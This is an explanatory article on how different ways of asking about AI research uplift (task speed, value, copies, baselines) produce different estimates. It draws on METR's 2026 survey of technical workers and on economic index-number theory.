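# How question framing shapes expert estimates of AI research uplift

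## What AI research uplift is and the ways of asking about it

AI research uplift is the factor by which AI raises what researchers achieve. An uplift of 2x means they achieve twice as much as they would without AI, and 1x means AI makes no difference. Uplift matters most at the companies that build AI, where researchers use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so any gain also helps to produce the next model. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because that would require knowing what the same researchers would have achieved over the same period without AI. Forecasters and companies have to estimate it, often by asking the researchers, and the estimate depends a good deal on exactly what they ask.

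Suppose a researcher at such a company has just worked a 160-hour month, half of it on code and half on reading, planning and meetings. Her coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself, makes coding five times as fast and changes nothing else. She can give several correct answers about how much it speeds up her work, depending on the question. For a typical piece of code, the answer is 5x. For all the work she actually did this month, it is 3x, because without AI the code would have taken 400 hours and the rest 80, or 480 in total. For the month she would have planned without AI, it is about 1.7x, because the 80 hours of coding would now take 16 and the total would fall from 160 hours to 96. If last year's agent made coding 2.5 times as fast, this month's work went 1.5 times as fast as it would have with that agent. And if her experiments had to wait for computing power,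 her company's next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

### Four levels

Estimates vary partly because questions about uplift are set at different levels. Uplift can refer to a single task, everything one person does, an organisation's output, or the pace of AI progress.

Uplift estimates for single tasks tend to be high. In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a note analysing 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing those estimates with the time staff spent gave time-savings factors from about 1.5x to about 13x. The note's author treats these as a soft upper bound on the staff's overall uplift, because the transcripts leave out the hours staff spent on other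 work and people use an agent where they expect it to help.

Two definitions of uplift for a whole person are in use. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, defines a serial uplift of N as AI being as useful as having every researcher work N times as fast at all activities, and a parallel uplift of N as AI being as useful as having N times as many researchers. Three people cannot always match one person working three times as fast, because some work has to be done in sequence, for instance when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The same AI will therefore usually have a higher parallel uplift than serial uplift.

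An organisation's uplift can be lower than that of its members when their work is held up by something AI has not made faster, such as a shared computing cluster. It can also be higher. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their own work, and noted that such answers leave out changes in how a company organises itself and research that AI systems do on their own.

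The last level is the pace of AI progress. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI improves because AI helps with the research. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so a large gain for researchers produces a smaller gain in the pace of progress, as Kwa's calculation for Anthropic shows. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the new code is as good as the old, and AI helps with nothing else, then a standard economic model gives a researcher uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Kwa then borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed grows as labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Raising 2.83 to the power 0.55 gives a progress multiplier of 1.77x.

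The figures of 8x, 2.8x and 1.8x all describe one company in one quarter. The inputs are open to dispute, since AI may write wordier code or code that wasn't much needed, and some of Kwa's colleagues think he relies too heavily on a single metric. But a smaller starting figure would lower all three numbers, and they would still differ.

### Compared with what?

Every uplift figure also needs a baseline to compare AI use against. The most common is work without AI. The researcher above got 3x on that baseline and 1.5x against last year's agent. If the AI of 2023 had made her coding 1.25 times as fast, her month's work would have taken 400 hours, and her uplift on that baseline would be 2.5x. People rarely state which baseline they mean. In a note on definitions, METR suggests using an average workday in 2021 as the no-AI baseline.

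A baseline can also be a named model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This is the gain from one model to another. The pilot did not measure the gain over working without AI, because no one in it worked unaided. If Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed on this task, for example, Fable 5's speedup over unaided work would be 3.6x.

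The same arithmetic works for survey answers. The median respondent in METR's survey estimated the value of their work, relative to working without AI, at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. Dividing 2 by 1.3 gives about 1.5x for the AI of 2026 relative to that of 2025. This is a rougher estimate because the ratio of two medians may differ from the typical respondent's own ratio.

Estimates of the pace of progress often use past years as the baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, so the part due to AI is somewhat less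 than the full 2x. But researchers already used AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would also include whatever it contributed then. Outsiders can't determine how much that was, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A forecaster who ignores the baseline can count AI's contribution twice. The growth rates of 2024 and 2025 already include some contribution from AI, so multiplying them by an uplift measured against no AI counts that contribution again.

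### Converting time saved into speed

Researchers and companies report uplift as time saved, extra output or a speed factor, and the three are easy to confuse. If AI cuts the time a task takes by a fraction s, the speed factor is 1/(1 − s). If people produce a fraction g more in the same time, the speed factor is 1 + g.

| Reported effect | Time for the same work, as a share of the old time | Speed factor |
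|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 0.80 | 1.25x |
| 50% less time | 0.50 | 2x |
| 80% less time | 0.20 | 5x |
| 19% more time | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 50% more done in the same time | 0.67 | 1.5x |

In the first formula, the factor rises faster as the share of time saved grows. Going from 20% to 25% raises it from 1.25x to 1.33x, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10x to 20x. When people think AI did nearly everything, small errors in what they remember can therefore produce very large factors.

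Ordinary language adds to the confusion, because "speeds up by 80%" can mean two different things. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude "speeds up individual tasks by about 80%". A reader could take this to mean 1.8 times the speed, which would cut the task to 50 minutes. METR reads it as an 80% cut in time, which leaves 18 minutes, or 5 times the speed. METR's own randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), also uses "speedup" for the percentage change in completion time, which METR acknowledges in a footnote is a mild abuse of language.

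Estimates of uplift also depend on how results are averaged across tasks. Suppose AI turns a ten-minute task into a fifteen-minute one and a ten-hour task into a five-hour one. The average of the two time ratios (1.5 and 0.5) is exactly 1, so AI seems to have no effect, yet total hours fall by almost half. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 programming tasks in METR's trial and found a slowdown of 19% or 24% (0.84x or 0.81x the speed without AI), depending on how he summarised the data. That gap is modest, but in an example he constructed, AI adds about 10% to the time under one summary and removes about 10% under another. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, which is what an employer usually wants to know.

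### Three ways of asking

A counterfactual question asks researchers to estimate what would have happened without AI, or with an older model. For example, how many hours would last month's work have taken you without AI? *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a study of climate scientists, asked all 13 participants how many person-hours a similar contribution would typically take them without an AI assistant. Such questions are easy to ask and can cover a whole job, but respondents have to imagine one side of the comparison.

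In an indifference question, the researcher names a trade that would leave them equally well off with and without AI, such as the least they would accept to work next month without AI tools. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a salary to keep the tools for one month. An answer in money is not an uplift factor, and it may be far from one, because the employer gets most of the benefit when an employee works faster. Kwa's definition of serial uplift suggests a version in better units for a research director: how much faster would your staff have to work before you would give up AI?

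The third way is to time the work. An experimenter randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, and the only question is how long each one took. In METR's 2025 trial, developers self-reported the hours they had actually worked on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

Even when work is timed, the measured speedup depends on what counts as finished. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two and finishes in thirty-four minutes, a speedup of 2.6x. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, a speedup of 15x, but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody else to find.

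### Framing effects and different quantities

Two questions can produce different numbers because of a framing effect or because they ask about different quantities. In a framing effect, the wording, format or context changes the answer although the quantity asked about is the same. One way to distinguish the two cases is to imagine a respondent who knows everything about the world with AI and the world without it. If this respondent would give the same number to both questions, any gap among real respondents is a framing effect. Otherwise, the questions measure different quantities, and better wording will not make the answers agree.

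Framing probably affected the climate scientists' answers to a second question, which asked for the speedup on a scale with no option between 1x and 2x–3x. A scientist who had worked 1.4 times as fast had to report either no gain or at least a doubling. With a 1.5x option, the same scientist would have given a different answer about the same work. METR found a less obvious case of framing in its own survey, where two questions it had designed to give equivalent answers produced noticeably different ones.

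Estimates can differ because they measure different quantities, as with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the accompanying paper gives a speedup of only 1.12x to 1.39x for GPT-5 once an expert has reviewed the output and redone what failed. Both figures can be right, because the first covers only the model's share of the job. The researcher's two estimates also measure different things, since the 3x is for the tasks she chose because she had AI and the 1.7x is for those she would have chosen without it. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its pace of progress, while Kwa's central estimate for researchers was about 2.5x. Kwa thought he and the company were probably just "estimating different quantities".

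Averaging conflicting answers can make sense when they come from different framings of one question. But a speed factor for code and a multiplier on AI progress measure different quantities, so their average is meaningless.

### Who uses the answers

Forecasters use uplift to judge how close AI is to doing AI research by itself, and they extrapolate the growth in uplift. A large uplift can change their forecasts substantially. The writer of a 2026 Redwood Research essay about a new Anthropic model, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, would expect advanced AI much sooner if the gain in the title were real. The essay does not take the company's survey figure at face value, and complains that the survey "doesn't have a clear correspondence to any particular notion of uplift".

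Companies use the answers to decide whether their models have reached a safety threshold, a level of capability or acceleration that calls for stronger precautions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends staff surveys as one of the easier measures for companies to adopt, and adds that policymakers may need such data to set regulatory thresholds. The quality of the questions therefore matters for safety. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. By November, however, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks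 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's threshold is about doubling the pace of AI progress, but staff mostly answer about their own work. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, if computing power stays fixed, doubling researchers' output makes AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 3.5x in their output.

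## What each question measures: old tasks, new tasks and value

The researcher with the faster coding agent had an uplift of 3x on the work she actually did and 1.7x on the month of work she would have planned without AI. Neither number measures how much more she achieved. METR separates these three quantities in a May 2026 note and shows that, under certain assumptions, her gain in achievement must lie between the other two.

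Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those the same person does when AI is available. New tasks don't have to involve AI, so a meeting counts as one if people still choose to hold it. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer they take without AI than with it, and uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Value uplift compares the value of a whole day's output with and without AI, and lets the person choose different tasks in the two cases.

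*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the note's mathematical companion, gives the measures as ratios. For each kind of task, h is the number of hours one task takes without AI, and a is the number with AI. The person does m of these tasks in a day without AI and n with AI. Σ is the sum over all kinds of task, and V is the value of a day's output.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Σ(h × m) / Σ(a × m) |
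| Value uplift | V(n) / V(m) |
| Uplift on new tasks | Σ(h × n) / Σ(a × n) |

V can be anything with a natural unit, such as revenue or the number of papers. Where value has no natural unit, Cunningham and Whitfill measure it in time. They divide the least time a person would need to achieve a given result without AI by the least time needed with AI. The two definitions agree if doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

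### Two worked examples

METR's example is a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day between writing documents and writing pull requests (sets of code changes for colleagues to review). The value of the day is √(documents × pull requests), so neither kind of work has any value without the other. Under this formula, the engineer always does best by spending four hours on each, no matter how fast either one goes.

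Suppose that without AI a document and a pull request each take an hour. In eight hours, the engineer produces four of each, worth √(4 × 4) = 4. If AI doubles the speed of pull requests but doesn't speed up documents, the engineer can produce four documents and eight pull requests in the same time.

- Old tasks: four documents and four pull requests took 8 hours without AI and take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it. The uplift is 8/6 = 1.33x, or +33%.
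- New tasks: four documents and eight pull requests take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it. The uplift is 12/8 = 1.5x, or +50%.
- Value: the new day is worth √(4 × 8) = 5.66. The uplift is 5.66/4 = 1.41x, or +41%.

In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour. Without AI, an engineer who spends four hours on each produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and the day is worth √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79. With AI, the same hours produce four documents and four pull requests, worth √(4 × 4) = 4.

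- Old tasks: four documents and 0.8 of a pull request took 8 hours and now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours. The uplift is 8/4.8 = 1.67x, or +67%.
- New tasks: four documents and four pull requests take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 20 = 24 hours without it. The uplift is 24/8 = 3x, or +200%.
- Value: 4/1.79 = 2.24x, or +124%.

The researcher also spends half her time on coding that AI makes five times as fast, so these numbers apply to her too. If METR's formula described the value of her work, she would be producing 2.24 times as much value. The examples also show that the choice of question matters more as AI improves. The highest answer is 12.5% above the lowest with a twofold speedup, and 80% above it with a fivefold speedup.

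Value uplift is lower than uplift on new tasks because nobody without AI would choose the new tasks. The engineer could match the value of 5.66 by hand by writing 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests, which would take 11.3 hours. Reproducing the actual four documents and eight pull requests would take 12 hours. In the fivefold case, matching the value by hand would take 17.9 hours and reproducing the work would take 24 hours.

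### Why value lies in between

The ordering does not depend on the square root. In the twofold case, the old tasks fit into six hours with AI, so in a full eight-hour day the engineer could do a third more of everything they did before, for a third more value. They are free to pick something better, so value uplift is at least 1.33x. Without AI, the new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of them in eight, for two thirds of their value. They chose the old tasks instead, so those must have been worth at least that much. Value uplift is therefore at most 1.5x.

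Economists make this argument about measuring inflation, with prices in place of hours and a household's budget in place of the working day. A. A. Konüs, an economist in Moscow, worked it out in 1924. He defined the true cost-of-living index as the cost of reaching a given level of wellbeing at new prices, divided by its cost at old prices (Diewert and Zelenyuk, 2023, *On the problem of the purchasing power of money*). Statisticians can't observe wellbeing, so they price a fixed basket of goods. Pricing the old basket gives the Laspeyres index, which generally overstates the rise in the cost of living because it ignores that people switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. Pricing the new basket gives the Paasche index, which generally understates the rise.

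AI reduces the time tasks take much as a price cut reduces what goods cost, so its effect can be measured with an index, the time with AI divided by the time without it. In the twofold case, the old tasks fall from 8 hours to 6 (an index of 0.75) and the new tasks from 12 hours to 8 (0.67), while the true index is 0.71. Uplift is one divided by the index, so a lower index means higher uplift. It is 1.33x for the old tasks, 1.5x for the new tasks and 1.41x for the true index.

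The upper and lower limits apply to a single number only if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Diewert (2021) notes in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* that evidence on household spending contradicts the equivalent assumption about consumers, who change the mix of what they buy as they get richer. If doubling everything does not double its value, uplift on old tasks is still a lower limit on value uplift measured at the old level of achievement, and uplift on new tasks is still an upper limit at the new level, but those two value uplifts may differ. Konüs proved that at some level in between, value uplift lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks.

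According to Diewert, the geometric mean of the two indexes (the square root of their product) should be a good approximation to the true index when the two are fairly close. For METR's examples it happens to be exact: √(1.33 × 1.5) is 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3) is 2.24. A survey could therefore ask about both sets of tasks and report the geometric mean, at least when the answers are not far apart.

### Cadillac tasks

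These measures will often differ widely, because AI makes some tasks far faster and leaves others unchanged. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares this to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time saved would suggest.

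In the report on its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of academics who use AI to make small websites. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so her uplift on new tasks is 3.9x. But if the website is worth about as much to her as six hours of her usual work, the week was worth 36 + 6 = 42 hours of her usual work, and her value uplift is 1.05x.

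The website is presumably worth less than 120 hours of her other work, because she never made one by hand, and at least four hours, because she spends that long on it now. That puts the value uplift between 1x and 3.9x. The geometric mean of those limits, about 2x, would be a poor guess if the website is a minor convenience.

Kwa uses the lower limit to argue that even barely useful code has some value. His examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Most people at METR get less than a 25x speedup on such work. If they spend an hour on a task that would take 25 hours by hand, the result must be worth at least an hour of the core coding they could have done by hand instead. Each of those 25 hours is therefore worth at least 4% as much as an hour of core coding.

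Four percent is a low minimum, and the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain by any factor. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its authors, who began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which can feel like a huge rise in productivity. But he had built almost no apps before, which Cunningham and Whitfill take as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the work they required. They suspect that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2–10x more productive while economic growth stays modest.

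The question "How long would this have taken without AI?" covers Cadillac tasks because "this" refers to the work the person has just done, which consists of new tasks. METR asked its own staff how many times faster they had completed the day's work with Claude Code, and explained that 2x meant the same tasks would have taken twice as long without it. One staff member also labelled eight pull requests, and would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

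When a question is vaguer, respondents have to choose the set of tasks themselves. "How much faster does AI make you?" could refer to old tasks or new ones, and METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's staff surveys have their new tasks in mind. Questions about old tasks are harder to answer, because respondents first have to imagine what they would have planned without AI. In its survey, METR tried to measure value directly by asking how many months it would take, without AI, to deliver "equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". The academic can leave the website out of her answer and imagine something more worthwhile in its place. But she then has to judge how valuable the website was, which is harder than judging how long it would have taken.

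### What time shares reveal

How people spend their time before and after they get AI gives some information about value without anyone having to judge it. Cunningham considers a person who spends a share s of their time on tasks that AI makes β times as fast. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily people shift between these tasks and the rest when relative costs change. At zero, they need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. At high values, one kind can easily replace the other. The ratio of new output to old is

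((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1)),

or simply β^s when ε is 1. Here s is the share before AI. The table applies his formulas to someone who spent 10% of their time on the affected tasks before AI made them five times as fast.

| Time share afterwards | Implied ε | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1.09x | 1.09x | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1 | 1.09x | 1.17x | 1.40x |
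| 36% | 2 | 1.09x | 1.40x | 2.43x |

Uplift on old tasks is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how people use the time they save. If they start spending a much larger share of their day on the tasks AI has sped up, value uplift is well above uplift on old tasks, and uplift on new tasks is higher still. If that share falls, the rest of the job is the bottleneck and all three measures are nearly equal.

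A single time share is much less informative. Cunningham calculates that a fivefold speedup on tasks that took 10% of a person's time before AI raises output by 8.7% when ε is 0 and by 40% when ε is 2. If the tasks take 10% of the person's time after AI instead, the increases are 40% and 8.7% respectively. The share of the working day that a company's staff spend on AI-assisted tasks is therefore little evidence of uplift unless the company also reports how much time they used to spend on those tasks.

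The method doesn't work for Cadillac tasks, whose share before AI was close to zero. Cunningham imagines a technology that cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that bought no gold before now spends 1% of its income on gold goods. Everything it now buys would have cost about twice its income at the old prices, but the household isn't twice as well off. Gold replaces steel only once it is very cheap, so no single elasticity describes the household's behaviour at all prices. The real gain depends on how much gold the household would buy at each price between the old and the new.

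The equivalent for AI is how the amount of a task people would do changes with the time it takes. Cunningham suggests an experiment in which a researcher adds a delay to each use of AI, such as a minute of solving CAPTCHA puzzles, and sees which tasks people stop doing. A simpler version is to ask people to list their tasks and mark those they would still choose to do without AI.

### When the ordering fails

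All of this assumes that people choose their tasks to get the most value, and METR lists several reasons they might not. People act on the uplift they believe they have, and they may be wrong about it. The developers in METR's trial, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may also use AI on work where it doesn't help yet, to learn how to use it. And employers can't easily get staff to maximise productivity.

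Mistakes like these can reverse the ordering. Suppose the engineer in the twofold case enjoys drafting documents with AI, although AI doesn't speed up the drafting, and moves two hours a day from pull requests to documents. The engineer now produces six documents and four pull requests a day, which would take 10 hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is 10/8 = 1.25x, lower than the 1.33x on old tasks. This output is worth √(6 × 4) = 4.90, so value uplift is 1.22x, below both of its supposed limits.

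Some evidence suggests that ordinary employees do not turn saved time into output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the country's central bank. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported an average cut of 3.8% in working time, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. Both figures rest on self-reports, and careless answers would also push the correlation towards zero. Staff at an AI company may be keener to produce more. Anyone who asks about value should specify whose value they mean. If leisure counts as a use of time, as it does in one version of Cunningham and Whitfill's model, workers can be choosing well by their own standards while their employer gains nothing.

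The measures also require dividing work into tasks, and there is no standard way to do this. If "translation" is a single task, a fivefold speedup on the paragraphs people now give to a chatbot looks like a fivefold speedup on all translation, even if those are easy paragraphs that nobody bothered to translate before. If people move to easier paragraphs while spending the same share of their time on translation, the old-task figure is too high as well.

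### Counting copies

METR's survey also asked how many people with the respondent's skills and knowledge, but without AI, the team would need to hire to replace the respondent. This is the one-person version of parallel uplift. It also measures value, because the team would not hire anyone to build the academic's website. Even so, the answer should usually be higher than value uplift, just as parallel uplift is usually higher than serial uplift. METR also expected higher answers, but its respondents did not clearly give them.

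In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why research is especially hard to split up. A second factory making the same goods can double the total, but a second research team making the same discovery adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the idea. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results. For work that is easy to divide, such as translating a stack of unrelated letters, three copies would do three times as much, and the two questions would have the same answer.

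The size of the penalty is mostly guesswork. It can be expressed as an exponent k, below 1, such that multiplying the staff by N has the same effect as making the original staff work N^k times as fast. The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a k of about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. On those figures, a fivefold increase from 800 researchers matches a speedup of 3.1x, and a 50-fold increase from 4,000 matches one of only 3.2x.

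Nobody has measured k for a single researcher. If it were 0.7, a value uplift of 2.24x would equal 3.2 copies, which is more than the 3x uplift on new tasks in METR's fivefold example. The copies answer can therefore fall outside the range that contains value uplift, even when respondents choose their tasks perfectly and make no errors of judgment. To convert a copies answer into a speed factor, a forecaster has to assume a value for k. For example, four copies means an uplift of 2.6x if k is 0.7, and 1.5x if k is 0.3.

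## One survey that asked the same people in several ways

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers the copies question, two other questions about value, and one about speed. Because the same people answered all four about the same work, their answers are the most direct evidence so far of how much an uplift estimate depends on the question.

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. About half were in the US and a quarter in Europe. Earlier surveys of comparable workers had at most about 130 respondents.

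METR found these people through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though METR's staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond. With such a low response rate, the sample could easily be unrepresentative. METR suspects those who finish such a survey may have thought a lot about the topic or have unusual views on AI.

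Self-selection among respondents is a serious problem for estimating the average uplift of technical workers. It matters less for comparing the questions, because a gap between two answers from the same people can't come from who chose to respond.

### The four questions

For the speed question, METR asked respondents how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For the other three, it defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The table shortens the value questions, but the May 2026 Financial Times newsletter *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces their wording.

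| Measure | Question | Answer that means 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How much longer would your tasks have taken without AI? | Twice as long |
| Value, in months | "How long would it have taken you, in months", to match the value of last month's work without AI? | Two months |
| Value, in copies | If your team replaced you with people who had your skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" | Two copies |
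| Value, as a fraction | If you lost your AI tools, "what fraction of the value you currently deliver" could you still produce? | Half |

The median answer was 3x for the speed question and ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the value questions. The Financial Times reports that answers to the fraction question were the lowest, at 1.6x. That figure seems to be a mean, since METR's lowest median is 1.4x.

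An employer who had run this survey could therefore have fairly announced that AI made its staff three times as fast, or that it raised the value of their work by 100%, or by 40%, because the same people's answers in one sitting supported all three claims.

### Months and fractions

Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should produce about half as much value in one month without it. METR therefore wrote the fraction question so that one divided by its answer would roughly equal the answer to the months question. To METR's surprise, the two sets of answers differed noticeably. If the fraction question is the one with a median of 1.4x, the typical respondent expected to keep about 71% of their value without AI, whereas an answer of two months implies keeping only 50%.

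Converting fractions into uplift factors can create a gap like this when the results are means. If one person answers 25% and another 75%, the mean answer of 50% converts to 2x, but the mean of their individual uplifts, 4x and 1.33x, is 2.67x. Medians don't have this problem, because the middle answer stays in the middle after conversion. So the gap between METR's medians must come from how people answered.

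Framing is the obvious possible explanation. In the months question, respondents estimate a time for a fixed value, and in the fraction question they estimate a value for a fixed time. An answer in months has no upper limit, but a fraction normally lies between 0 and 1, so a respondent with an uplift of 5x has to say that four fifths of their value would disappear without AI, which some people may be reluctant to do. The months question is also about not having had AI last month, while the fraction question is about losing it now. That difference should push the fraction answers towards higher uplift, not lower, because suddenly losing AI in the middle of a project should hurt more than planning the month without it. METR's two questions differ in all these ways at once, so the results can't show which difference matters.

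Some respondents may also have given different answers because the right answers were different. Suppose AI doubles the amount of work a researcher gets through, but quadrupling her work only doubles its value to her team, because she does the most important things first. Without AI, she would need two months to match last month's work. In one month without AI, she would do the more important half of that work, which is worth 71% as much as the whole. Both answers would be correct, but the first gives an uplift of 2x and the second gives 1.4x.

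Cunningham and Whitfill's two definitions of value uplift differ in the same way. The months question resembles their definition in terms of time, while the fraction question asks for the plain ratio of values. But returns would have to diminish steeply to explain the whole gap, and it seems unlikely that most respondents considered diminishing returns at all. Framing probably accounts for much of the gap.

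Whatever the cause, two careful wordings of what looks like one question gave answers that may differ by about 40%. A company that switched wordings between two staff surveys could report a large rise in uplift even though the work had not changed.

### Copies

METR expected respondents to give higher numbers when answering in copies than in months, because copies working in parallel lose some efficiency. If the exponent for that loss is 0.7, a respondent who answers two months should answer 2.7 copies. METR did not clearly find this difference. No value question had a median above 2x.

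Many respondents may have had a general sense that AI doubles what they do, and said "two" whether the question was about months or people. This seems more likely than that they expected coordination to be easy with copies of themselves, who would already know the project and agree about how to do it. Some may also have rounded to whole numbers, writing 1 or 2 copies when their true answer was 1.4.

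If respondents ignored the efficiency lost by working in parallel, forecasters should be careful about correcting for it. Converting two copies into a speed factor with the same exponent gives 1.6x. That would be right for someone who had considered coordination and settled on two copies, but too low for someone who simply meant "twice as much" without accounting for coordination.

### Speed and value

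The gap between speed and value was in the direction METR expected, but smaller. After its note on task substitution, METR (2026) expected to find many people with Cadillac tasks like the academic's website, which gave her an uplift of 3.9x in speed but perhaps 1.05x in value, a ratio of 3.7. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample, so many respondents could have had such tasks.

The median speed answer was only 1.5 to 2.1 times the value medians, though this is higher than the ratio of 1.3 in METR's example of the engineer whose pull requests became five times as fast. The survey's ratio is somewhat uncertain because the speed median is close to a boundary in the distribution of answers and can change depending on how many respondents METR removes.

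The gap could be modest partly because AI also lets people do important things they could not do before. METR notes that speed measures can miss this gain. A biologist who can now analyse her own data might benefit much more than the hours saved suggest, which would bring her value answer closer to her speed answer, or above it.

The other likely reason is that people think about speed even when asked about value. METR's impression is that respondents commonly do this, and it concedes that value is harder to think about. One of the newsletter's two writers, a data columnist, tried the questions on his own job. He guessed that last month's work would have taken an extra week without AI, and that he could produce about 80% of the value without it. Both answers come to 1.25x, and he was pleased that they matched. But he wrote that two of the five extra days were for additions that readers might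 not have missed. If he had left those out, as the months question requires, his answer for a month of 20 working days would have been 23 days, or 1.15x. He had explained the difference between speed and value earlier in the same newsletter, and most of METR's respondents will have given it less thought.

If many people answered like this, the true gap between speed and value is wider than the survey found, and the value figures are too high.

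### Estimates for 2025 and 2027

For one of the value questions, METR also asked for an estimate for March 2025 and a forecast for March 2027. The medians were 1.3x for 2025, 2x for 2026 and 2.5x for 2027. Respondents thought their uplift had grown by about 54% over the past year, and expected it to grow by 25% over the next.

The wording was the same for all three dates, so differences in wording can't explain the rise. But respondents gave all three numbers in a single sitting in early 2026, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. People who feel that AI has improved a lot may remember last year's tools as worse than they found them at the time. METR would like to ask the same people the same questions again and compare their forecasts with their later reports. That would show whether people's reports are stable over time, but it wouldn't detect someone who overestimates by half every year.

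The forecast is also less robust than the earlier figures in the series. When METR applied a much stricter filter for careless answers, the 2027 figure rose somewhat.

### Checking answers against each other

METR gave respondents points for suspicious answers and removed everyone with more than five. This excluded 10 of the 359 respondents (3%), leaving 349.

Some of the checks compared the value answers. METR gave one point if a person's answers in months and copies differed by a factor of three, and a second point if they differed by a factor of ten. It was stricter about answers in months and fractions because it had meant those to match, giving one point at a factor of two and another at a factor of four. Answers that disagreed about whether AI helped at all added at least three points. Other checks had nothing to do with uplift. For example, people got three points for claiming more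 experience with coding agents than with language models in general, and one for listing activities that added up to at least 150% of their working time.

METR takes the low number of removals as a sign that the answers were broadly consistent, but the number is also low because the cut-off is lenient. Someone who answered eight months, eight copies and 50% would have claimed an uplift of 8x twice and 2x once, which earns three points and keeps the person in the sample. Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time, followed by a large fall in uplift from one date to a later one. Most of METR's main results stay about the same wherever it sets the cut-off.

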